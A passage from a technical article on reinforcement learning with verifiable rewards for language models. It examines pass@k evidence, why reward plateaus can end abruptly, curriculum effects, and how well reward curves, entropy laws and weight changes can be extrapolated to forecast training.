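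The two papers also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues studied models trained mostly with pass/fail rewards, and Sun and colleagues' own pass/fail run on HAS made no progress. The partial credit added information that pass/fail rewards do not contain. The model had also already proposed the right general method in its failed BRRR answer, a machine that keeps track of how much of the sequence it has matched. Training taught it to carry out this method in an unfamiliar language. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a new ability to include combining solvable steps into a solution that the model could not produce before, and HAS meets that definition.

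The bouncing-ball model also solved 60–70% of problems that combined variations it had only practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity, up from almost none before training. Its accuracy stayed near zero on special cases in which the ball repeats the same path forever.

### How solid is the pass@k evidence?

An earlier reply to Yue and colleagues was *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Sun and colleagues, this training expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the starting model did poorly, particularly puzzles about letters drawn on a grid.

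In the single-author preprint *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested the ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems. The model scored 11.4 points higher than its starting model with one attempt but 2.1 points lower with 128. Longer training therefore did not prevent a loss on competition mathematics at 128 attempts, though this does not refute the claim about letter puzzles.

Yang also found much of the earlier evidence weaker than it looked. His test requires the trained model to be clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger number, on the same problems. Yue and colleagues had used four models from Zeng and colleagues. Only one of the four passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for multiple tests. But many of these tests had little statistical power, so failing to confirm a loss does not show that there was none.

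The token limit can also determine the result. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR-trained model, to its starting model on the same 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | Does the starting model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but not confirmed |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

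The tightest token limit hid the starting model's advantage when models were given many attempts. On the 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their starting model, but neither of two 7-billion-parameter models clearly did. In Yang's own training runs, all four GRPO models fell behind at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

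Other 2026 papers report both gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its starting model could solve and gained 5.4% new ones. Some of this change is probably luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has only a 40% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop that would equal one problem on a 30-problem test.

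*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning depended on earlier training. It mainly sharpened models already trained on written solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to show whether that gain lasts, because Yue and colleagues sometimes saw the starting model overtake the RL-trained one only after hundreds of attempts.

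*KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information and found that two attempts by the trained model beat sixteen by the starting model. The same result could occur if training had only made the model more reliable. Questions that the trained model solved and the earlier one had not are stronger evidence, although how strong depends on how many attempts the earlier model had made. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* changed the training objective and raised pass@k above the starting model's in most of its tests, even at very large k.

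For predicting jumps, Yang's results on individual problems are more useful than the averages. Training raised accuracy on most hard problems, but on 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, the trained model settled on a wrong answer and stopped succeeding. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, so an engineer could not have used its success rate to predict which one it would master. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

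## Why can a long plateau end suddenly?

A model that learns from its own successes learns slowly while it rarely succeeds, and faster as it succeeds more often. This feedback can produce a long plateau followed by a steep rise, without any change in the training setup. Pass/fail scoring of long answers makes the rise steeper, and easier problems in the training set can affect how long the plateau lasts.

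### More success gives the model more to learn from

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is mixed, as given in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

$$s(p; G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

When the success rate p is small, this is close to G × p, so a tenfold rise in p produces almost ten times as many useful groups. The table applies the formula to R1-Zero's batches of 32 questions with 16 answers each.

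| Success rate | Chance that a group is mixed | Mixed groups per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 26 |
| 0.5 | Almost 100% | 32 |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold success rate below which most groups give the model no learning signal. For groups of 16, the threshold is about 4%. At the worst point in the training the paper describes, 85% of groups gave no signal.

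*ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that the squared advantages in a mixed group add up to the same total whether the group contains one success or eight, so the overall size of the signal is the same. Difficulty changes how often a signal arrives and also how noisy it is. When a group has only one success, the model learns how to succeed from a single answer and picks up that answer's accidental features too, which makes the update noisy (*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026)).

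An average success rate can hide large differences between questions. If a model solves each question 1% of the time, 15% of groups of 16 attempts are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect answers. If it solves a tenth of the questions 10% of the time and never solves the rest, the average is still 1%, but only 8% of groups are mixed. The second model may still improve sooner, because its mixed groups all come from questions it is already close to learning.

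The share of groups without a signal is also hard to interpret by itself, because it includes groups in which every answer is right. In a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found such groups in 54% of steps early in training and 62% late. A rising share can mean that the model is answering more questions correctly every time or failing more of them every time.

### A model with a single choice

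A simplified example, which doesn't describe a real run, illustrates how this feedback shapes the reward curve. Suppose a language model chooses once per problem between an approach that always works and one that never does. It picks the working approach with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a preference score.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed choices of this kind under REINFORCE, an older algorithm that reinforces each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. For a single choice, their equations reduce to

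$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where t counts training steps and k sets the speed of learning. While p is small, growth is proportional to p squared. One factor of p is there because the model has to try the working approach before it can earn a reward for it. The other comes from the way scores turn into probabilities. Raising θ by 0.1 moves p from 0.5 to 0.525, but only from 0.001 to 0.0011.

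For small p, the equation implies that 1/p falls by k at every step. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 takes 1/p from 1,000 to 100, which needs 900/k steps. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes it from 100 to 10, which needs only 90/k. The first tenfold improvement takes ten times as long as the second. The full equation, with k set to 1, gives nearly the same result:

| Success rate | Steps needed | Gain in percentage points | Gain as a multiple |
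|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 9 | 10 times |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 80 | 9 times |

The model's success rate stays below 1% for 88% of this run, then rises by 80 percentage points in under 3% of the run. The same equation governs every step, so the jump has no separate cause.

Schaul and colleagues found no plateaus when they trained their model by supervised learning, which shows the model the right choice even when it would have chosen something else. Reinforcement learning does not do this, so a model that starts badly lacks that help. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves for a related setting that training eventually reaches the best choice. But the guaranteed time grows roughly with the inverse square of the best choice's lowest probability during the run, so it is little use for predicting when a plateau will end.

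### Flat on one scale, rising on another

On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100%, the first 905 steps of the example look flat. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same height, the curve rises from the start but still steepens towards the end. By step 450, the success rate is only 0.18%, about a quarter of the way from 0.1% to 1% on this axis.

Detecting this rise takes many samples. At a success rate of 0.001, 10,000 attempts produce about 10 successes, give or take three. At the same rate, a test with one attempt at each of 500 problems would produce no successes 61% of the time. R1-Zero's training generated 10,000 answers in about 20 steps, so a large run's training logs can contain enough attempts to show the rise even when its held-out tests do not.

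Detecting the early improvement in the example takes about 40,000 attempts at each point, much like detecting a doubling during the HAS plateau. That many attempts would produce about 40 successes at the start and 73 at step 450.

An engineer who knew that the run followed this equation could estimate when the jump would come, because 1/p falls in a straight line. Using the two counts from 40,000 attempts, the engineer would estimate a jump between about step 750 and step 1,250. The jump actually comes at about step 1,000. But in a real run, nobody knows in advance which equation applies.

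Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, compared language models of different sizes by sampling each problem until the model had solved it once or twice, up to a limit such as 100,000 attempts. Small models that seemed to have no ability succeeded in around 1 in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size. The method does not suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing already produces a high score.

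### How the algorithm changes the plateau

The p-squared rule depends on how the algorithm weights successes. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several common algorithms each maximise a different increasing function of the success probability. These functions give different plateaus in the one-choice model.

| Algorithm | What it maximises | Growth while p is small | Time from 0.001 to 0.01, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 |
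|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | Proportional to p² | 10 times as long |
| GRPO with very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | Proportional to p^1.5 | About 3 times as long |
| Sampling until a fixed number of answers are correct | log p | Proportional to p | Equally long |

With groups of only 16, GRPO behaves much more like REINFORCE at low success rates. Nearly every group that contains a success then contains exactly one, and that success always gets an advantage of 3.87, so the training signal can grow only as more groups contain a success. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that the first tenfold improvement still takes about nine times as long as the second.

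The last algorithm in the table removes the slowdown only if progress is plotted against steps. At a success rate of 0.001, it needs about 1,000 attempts for each correct answer, so growth per attempt is still proportional to the square of the success rate. The filter that Yu and colleagues added to GRPO, which keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups, has the same effect at low success rates. It can shorten a plateau on a chart of steps, but getting through the plateau still takes just as much computing power.

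Real runs also use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the updates and can make small ones larger, so the exact powers of p in the table are unlikely to hold.

### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

A score can also jump because of how it combines the parts of an answer. Suppose a solution has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of a fully correct solution is then the per-step accuracy raised to the 20th power.

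| Accuracy per step | Fully correct solutions |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps, all of which must be correct. Raising the accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.85 adds less than three percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 24. If a model's accuracy on individual steps improved at a constant rate, its score would therefore barely move for a long time and then rise sharply.

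*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that abilities can seem to appear suddenly as language models grow larger because of how they are scored. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models improved sharply with size when only a fully correct number counted. When the researchers instead counted how many digits had to be changed to correct the same answers, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models got some answers entirely right. More than 92% of the sudden abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing measures.

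Later work found jumps that remain under a different measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the right answer on two exam benchmarks, and found that it improved only once the prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition with different random seeds, and the models' results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. Hu and colleagues object that a smoother measure cannot explain why the rate of fully correct answers rises, which is usually what people care about. When they sampled heavily, progress on some tasks was gradual but still accelerated more than the usual scaling law for model size allows.

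None of these studies examined RLVR, where all-or-nothing scoring affects what the model learns as well as how its progress is measured. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves a 20-step problem only about once in 87 attempts. It therefore has few successes to learn from, which slows the learning itself and not just the measured progress. In the Manufactoria experiments, the model made no progress with a pass/fail reward until the researchers had first trained it with partial credit.

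### How easier problems can prepare harder ones

Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems, so a model can keep learning while its score on the hard ones is zero. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* analyses this case mathematically. In the paper's task, a model receives a starting state and a list of L operations, applies them in order and gives the final state. For example, the operations could rearrange a row of cards. The reward is 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. Only a longer list makes a problem harder.

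The model is a small transformer that can already carry out any single operation, and this ability stays fixed during training. Training changes only the attention layer, which has to pick the right operation from the list at each step. At first, this layer gives every operation equal attention.

When all training problems have the same length, training works up to a length C_B, a constant that depends on how strong the frozen skill is. On problems longer than 2C_B, the model starts at chance level (1/d for d possible states), and the learning signal shrinks exponentially with length. Supervised training that gives feedback after every operation overcomes this problem.

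The main results concern mixtures of problem lengths. The shortest problems have length C_B, each subsequent length is R times the one before, up to a maximum of L_max, and all lengths are equally common. R therefore represents the gap in difficulty between neighbouring lengths. The researchers call a length visible once the model solves 1% of its problems and mastered once it solves 99%. They prove bounds on two waiting times, shown here without constants and logarithmic factors, where η is the size of each update.

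| | From mastering one length until the next is visible | From visible to mastered |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps (Theorem 5.1) | About (L_max/η) × d^(C_B − 1) | At most (L_max/η) × the new length |
| Moderate gaps (Theorem 5.2) | At most (L_max/η) × d^(C_B·R/(C_B + R) − 1) | At most (L_max/η) × the new length |

Gaps are "large" if R keeps growing as d grows, and "moderate" if R stays at a fixed value of at least 2. For C_B = 10 and R = 2, the exponent of d is 9 with large gaps and at most 0.67 with moderate ones. The rise from visible to mastered is short compared with the long plateau because every length in the theory is smaller than d. Large gaps therefore produce a long plateau followed by an abrupt rise, while with moderate gaps the model moves from one level to the next after much shorter waits.

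### Improvement that the reward does not show

Problems of every length train the same attention score, q, which determines how much attention the model gives the right operation. If there are L operations and the others score zero, the right one's share of attention is e^q/(e^q + L − 1). When training on short problems raises q, it therefore also raises this share on long problems.

| Score q | Attention on the right operation, 5 steps | Attention on the right operation, 35 steps |
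|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 37% |
| 5 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 97% |

When q rises from 5 to 7, the model improves little on five-step problems, which it already handles well. On 35-step problems, it goes from often attending to the wrong operation to rarely doing so. The model is therefore getting closer to solving the hard problems, even though its reward on them may still be near zero and its reward on the easy ones has almost levelled off.

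The plateau lasts so long because this hidden progress slows down. The learning signal from problems of length L is proportional to

$$\Delta^L (1 - \Delta)$$

where Δ is roughly the accuracy per step. On long problems, Δ^L is tiny until the accuracy per step is high. On short problems, 1 − Δ shrinks as the model approaches perfection. If the gap between lengths is large, the signal from the short problems has almost died out by the time the long ones begin to contribute. If the gap is moderate, the two signals overlap.

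Under this theory, a developer who removes problems as soon as the model has mastered them could prolong the plateau on harder ones. GRPO also limits what the model learns from mastered problems, because a group with no wrong answers doesn't affect the update. At a success rate of 99.9%, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a wrong answer.

### What the experiments found

The researchers first tested the theory on a small transformer that adds numbers on a clock with 96 positions. When they trained it on one length at a time, it learned five-step problems almost perfectly, but its reward on 15-step and 45-step problems stayed nearly flat. Training on a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems (R = 3) led to relatively steady progress from one length to the next. With a mixture of 5- and 35-step problems (R = 7), the reward on the longer problems stayed near zero for the whole run.

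They then used GRPO to train two Qwen models to multiply whole numbers of equal length. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, with eight answers per question. When trained on a single number length, the 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps on three-digit and four-digit numbers but stayed at zero on five-digit ones. The 4-billion-parameter model learned all three lengths tested (four, five and six digits) and also improved on numbers with up to nine digits.

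| Model | Digits in the narrow-gap mixture | Digits in the wide-gap mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With narrow gaps between problem lengths, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the previous length had clearly improved, and the model eventually solved some of the hardest problems. With wide gaps, accuracy on the second length went through a long plateau. The model never solved any of the hardest problems, so for these the experiments show the predicted plateau but not the jump that should end it.

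The comparison for the larger model is also flawed because its wide-gap mixture goes up to 18 digits and its narrow-gap mixture only to 10. The 18-digit problems could have stayed at zero simply because they are so hard. Long multiplication takes 324 single-digit multiplications for two 18-digit numbers and 100 for two 10-digit numbers. The smaller model's mixtures are a better test because both end at nine digits, and the narrow-gap mixture even has a smaller share of nine-digit problems.

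Zero accuracy in these tests does not rule out slow progress. The researchers tested 200 problems per length every 25 steps, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Testing this way misses right answers that the model would only occasionally sample.

The experiments also leave the hidden improvement largely untested. The researchers report how accurately the small transformer's attention picks out the right operation when it trains on one length, but they don't report this for the mixed runs, where the theory predicts that attention improves during a plateau. Training on a single length did improve performance on longer numbers, so practice on easier problems can help with harder ones.

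### Where the theory may not apply

Several assumptions make the theory tractable but limit what it can explain about a run like R1-Zero's. The model has one attention layer and a nearly perfect skill that never changes, and the proofs use average updates, which leave out the randomness of sampling. The results describe how waiting times grow as d becomes very large, so they cannot be used to predict the step at which a particular run will jump.

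The most restrictive assumption is that hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. The researchers point out that real hard problems may need rare skills that easy problems don't exercise, and that their analysis does not cover planning or search. If a hard problem needs a skill that no easier problem uses, the model could master all the easier problems without getting closer to solving the hard one. The Manufactoria model that trained on COMPR before HAS may be an example, since its accuracy on HAS stayed low.

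Easier problems can also slow down harder ones. In the theory, all lengths push the attention score in the same direction, but Schaul and colleagues studied two tasks that share a parameter and push it in opposite directions. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates on the two tasks, and v₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and v₂ = J₂(1 − J₂), their equation for the first task becomes

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = v_1\,(2v_1 - v_2)$$

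If the model solves the first task 1% of the time and the second 50% of the time, v₁ is about 0.01 and v₂ is 0.25, so J₁ falls. It starts to rise again only when the model has nearly mastered the second task, which brings v₂ close to zero. With eight tasks that interfered in this way, the model typically learned a few together and then went through a series of plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. In such a run, successes on the hardest task could become rarer before the jump.

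## How far ahead can a reward curve be extrapolated?

Engineers can forecast a run's score by fitting a formula to the reward curve so far and extending it to later steps. The best-tested formula closely predicted the second half of several long runs, but those runs had already made about 90% of their eventual gain by the halfway point. No published test appears to show such a formula predicting a jump.

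### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to compare ways of running reinforcement learning. They describe the pass rate R after C GPU-hours as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R₀ | Pass rate before reinforcement learning |
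| A | Ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited computing power |
| C_mid | GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain |
| B | Steepness of the rise |

The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much computing power, which is 81 times as much for B = 1 and nine times for B = 2.

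Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The researchers set aside 1,000 randomly chosen problems from the same collection and tested the model on them every 100 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem. With 16,000 answers per test, random sampling shifts the average by at most about 0.4 percentage points, so these curves are much less noisy than AIME scores.

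The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. In that period the reward rose quickly and almost in a straight line, and in less stable setups it sometimes levelled off early or strayed from the curve. Leaving this period out did not change the predicted ceiling for the longest run. But in a run with an early plateau, the same rule could remove the jump from the data.

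### How well did early fits predict the longest runs?

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours over 7,400 steps. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. Extrapolation was also accurate for a run with Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, and for several shorter runs. Three repeats of one 8-billion-parameter run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so chance had little effect on the ceiling.

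The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the formula. A power law, which researchers use to forecast pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data, while the real curve levelled off near 65%. Leaving the first 5,000 GPU-hours out of the fit lowered the power law's estimate to 74%. The S-curve's estimate was 64.5% in both fits.

Khatri and colleagues describe these forecasts as extrapolations from the initial stages of training. Their fitted values show how much of the improvement had already happened by the time each forecast began:

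| Run | Fit ends at | Share of gain made by then | Forecast ends at | Share of gain made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 GPU-hours | 90% | 16,000 GPU-hours | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, large batch | 50,000 GPU-hours | 93% | 100,000 GPU-hours | 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 90% | 45,000 GPU-hours | 98% |

In the longest run, the second 50,000 GPU-hours added only about 5% of the total gain. That would be about three percentage points even if the model had started from a pass rate of zero. The forecast was accurate, but guessing that the score would barely change would have been nearly as good. The fits are more useful for comparing training methods, because they show which ones are about to level off.

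The forecasts also depend on the run staying stable. The researchers' initial setup broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit. Some runs with a different training objective suddenly lost performance partway through. The fitted curve cannot describe such a drop because it only rises.

A change to the training setup also makes an earlier fit obsolete. Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the fitted ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%, but moved the halfway point from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the run with the shorter limit had made about 70% of its gain, compared with about 12% for the run with the longer limit. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's length limit at step 8,200, so a curve fitted before then would not have applied to the rest of the run.

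### Similar beginnings, different ceilings

An S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its early part because curves with very different ceilings can start almost the same way. For example, when B = 1, a curve with a total gain (A − R₀) of 40 percentage points and a halfway point of 1,000 GPU-hours starts almost the same way as one with a gain of 60 points and a halfway point of 1,500 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Gain so far, 40-point curve | Gain so far, 60-point curve | Difference |
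|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 300 | 9.2 points | 10.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 20.0 points | 24.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 36.4 points | 52.2 points | 15.8 points |

While C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is approximately

$$(A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

With B = 1, only the ratio of total gain to C_mid matters early in training, and both curves have the same ratio (0.4/1,000 = 0.6/1,500). At 100 GPU-hours, they differ by 0.1 points, while sampling alone can shift a test score by 0.4 points. The curves become easy to tell apart only around their halfway points.

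A jump is the extreme case of this problem. The S-curve can describe one if B is very large. With B = 40, for example, the model goes from 10% to 90% of its gain with 12% more computing power. But with 80% of the computing power needed to reach the halfway point, it has made 0.013% of the gain. Before the jump, the data would look flat and would fit any later halfway point equally well.

None of the final fits that Khatri and colleagues report for their large-scale runs comes close to this. B ranges from 1.09 to 2.44, so the main rise spans a 6- to 56-fold increase in computing power. They had also fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, which makes a long stretch of near-zero accuracy less likely. Their success therefore does not show how the method would work on a run like that on the HAS puzzles, where accuracy stayed under 1% for about 450 steps.

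### Straight lines instead of ceilings

Researchers who cannot afford to train until the reward levels off have started fitting straight lines to the reward curve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play chess, first on human games, then on worked examples of reasoning, and finally on chess puzzles with a pass/fail reward for the whole sequence of moves.

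In most of these runs, the data did not reach far enough to determine A. The researchers could fit ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models, where the estimates ranged from 12% to 47%. Doing the same for larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning per run. For the main analysis they used

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

where R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of computing power, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. This is what the S-curve looks like over a short stretch. The slope b is therefore only valid locally, and Shen and colleagues warn against reading the line as a promise of unlimited improvement.

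The researchers could partly forecast these lines before reinforcement learning began. Models with a lower prediction error after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster. To test the forecasts, the researchers left out each of 36 runs in turn and predicted its scores from the other 35. The predictions were typically off by about two percentage points when they also had to estimate the pretraining error, and by about one point when they had measured it. When they left out every run of the largest model size, the predictions for those runs were off by nearly five points.

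These errors are small partly because some scores changed little. For the median run, the forecast was worse than a flat line at that run's average score when the pretraining error was estimated, but better when it was measured. The method therefore predicts a run's approximate final score better than the path to it, and predicting when a change will happen depends on the path.

### Twice the computing power

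Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared straight lines with S-curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much computing power as in the first 200 steps.

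Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the S-curve were often almost indistinguishable, so the quality of the fit gave little reason to prefer either. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted.

The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more. The tests were also harder than those of Khatri and colleagues, who tested on problems held out from the training dataset. A model can keep improving steadily on the kind of problem it practises while its performance on other kinds changes differently.

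The fitted ceilings show the same weakness as the invented curves above. On MATH-500, the two trained models had nearly equal scores at step 200 but very different fits:

| Training problems | Score at step 200 | Fitted ceiling | Fitted halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.4% | 100%, the highest value allowed | 4,170 GPU-hours |
| Mathematics and code | 88.3% | 90.4% | 590 GPU-hours |

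The unit used to measure training can change the fitted ceiling. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the model trained on mathematics and code had a fitted ceiling of 48.5% when training was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so the GPU-hours fit allowed a further improvement of 11.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the steps fit.

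Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified model of training, in which reinforcement learning makes useful strategies more likely. The derivation explains why a smooth formula can work for a while, but it applies only over a limited range and only once the model's skill at carrying out the strategies has stopped changing.

### Forecasts from entropy

Reward is not the only quantity that researchers have used for forecasts. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a law that links the score R to the model's entropy H:

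$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here a and b are constants fitted to the run. The score rises as entropy falls. At zero entropy, the formula gives a ceiling of b − a, because the model has no exploration left to exchange for accuracy. *PEAR* (2025) summarises their explanation, which is that entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely and led to better-than-average results.

The law relates the score to the entropy at the same step, so an engineer would need to forecast the entropy at step 5,000 to forecast the score at that step. If the score jumped while a and b stayed the same, entropy would have to drop sharply at the same time.

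Khatri and colleagues found that runs can also differ greatly in performance when their entropy is nearly the same. They compared batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy was similar at each step, but the larger batch led to much better results on other benchmarks throughout training. The law might still work within each run, but constants fitted to one run would not fit the other.

A model can have low entropy and still be wrong. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

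### Extrapolating the model itself

Another approach is to predict the model's parameters, or weights, instead of its score. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the weights before reinforcement learning from those after it. For each weight matrix, this gives a matrix of changes, ΔW. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest:

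$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\mathsf{T}} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\mathsf{T}} + \dots$$

The vectors u and v give the direction of each pattern, and σ gives its size. The researchers kept only the largest pattern, scaled it up to match the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. On average, this recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance. This method did not work for models trained by imitating worked solutions, whose changes were spread over many patterns.

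The largest pattern also changed in a nearly straight line during training. Cai and colleagues measured its direction at successive checkpoints and found that it had a linear relationship with accuracy, with an average R² of 0.914 (1 would be a perfect fit). Such a fit is easier to achieve when each direction has thousands of components and there are far fewer checkpoints, so their forecasts are stronger evidence. They predicted the final weight changes from an early stretch of training and kept more than 96% of the fully trained model's performance, while speeding up training by up to 2.5 times. At that speed-up, the early stretch would be about 40% of the run.

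Extrapolating the weights could, in principle, predict a jump that the reward curve does not show, because weights can change steadily even when accuracy changes unevenly. When Cai and colleagues gradually scaled up the largest pattern, accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off and peaked when the pattern was at about 70% of its full size. During a plateau, an engineer could extrapolate the weights, build the predicted model, and test it on problems the current model cannot solve. If the predicted model solved them, the engineer would have a warning before the jump.

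The published tests measure accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, not whether the method can predict when a missing skill will appear. Prediction would also be harder during a plateau. If the model almost never solves a family of problems, training has hardly begun to adjust the weights to solve them, so the early direction of the weight changes may come mostly from other problems. Cai and colleagues also found that the largest pattern captured slightly less of the improvement early in training, before the changes had settled into a stable direction.

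### How a smooth average can hide jumps

The S-curve fits an average over many problems, and such an average can be smooth even if every single problem jumps. Suppose a model always solves 250 of 1,000 test problems from the start and never solves 355 of them. Each of the other 395 problems flips at some moment from never solved to always solved. If the share that has flipped by C GPU-hours is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

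then the average pass rate is exactly the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues, with R₀ = 25% and A = 64.5%. Every improvement in this example is a jump, but each one moves the average by only 0.1 points. A model that improved gradually on all 395 problems could produce the same curve. The quality of the fit therefore shows nothing about whether individual skills appear suddenly.

A smooth average makes it unlikely that many problems went from unsolved to solved at the same time. If 40 of the 1,000 problems depended on one skill and the model learned it between two tests, the average would rise by four points, well above the sampling noise. If only five problems depended on it, the average would rise by half a point, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

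Cheng and colleagues saw the difference between averages and individual problems in their results. They sampled 1,024 answers per problem before and after training, and some problems changed far more than the average, or in the opposite direction:

| Problem | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Average for the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving three boxes to their targets (BoxNet) | 0 | 749 | Fell from 9.1% to 7.3% |
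| Adding up differences between pairs of numbers (CodeContests) | 375 | 0 | Rose from 19.7% to 31.6% |
| Switching on lamps with the fewest moves (CodeContests) | 0 | 74 | Rose from 19.7% to 31.6% |

The BoxNet result comes from Gemma-3-12B-IT after training on mathematics, and the other two come from Qwen3-14B-Base after training on mathematics and code. After training, Gemma solved a BoxNet problem it had previously failed on every attempt, but its average BoxNet score fell. These counts come only from before and after training, so they do not show whether the changes were sudden.

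Shen and colleagues tracked how training changed a model's move preferences on easy and hard chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened more wrong moves. An average score combines all three effects, so the gains and losses partly cancel.

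### What to plot separately

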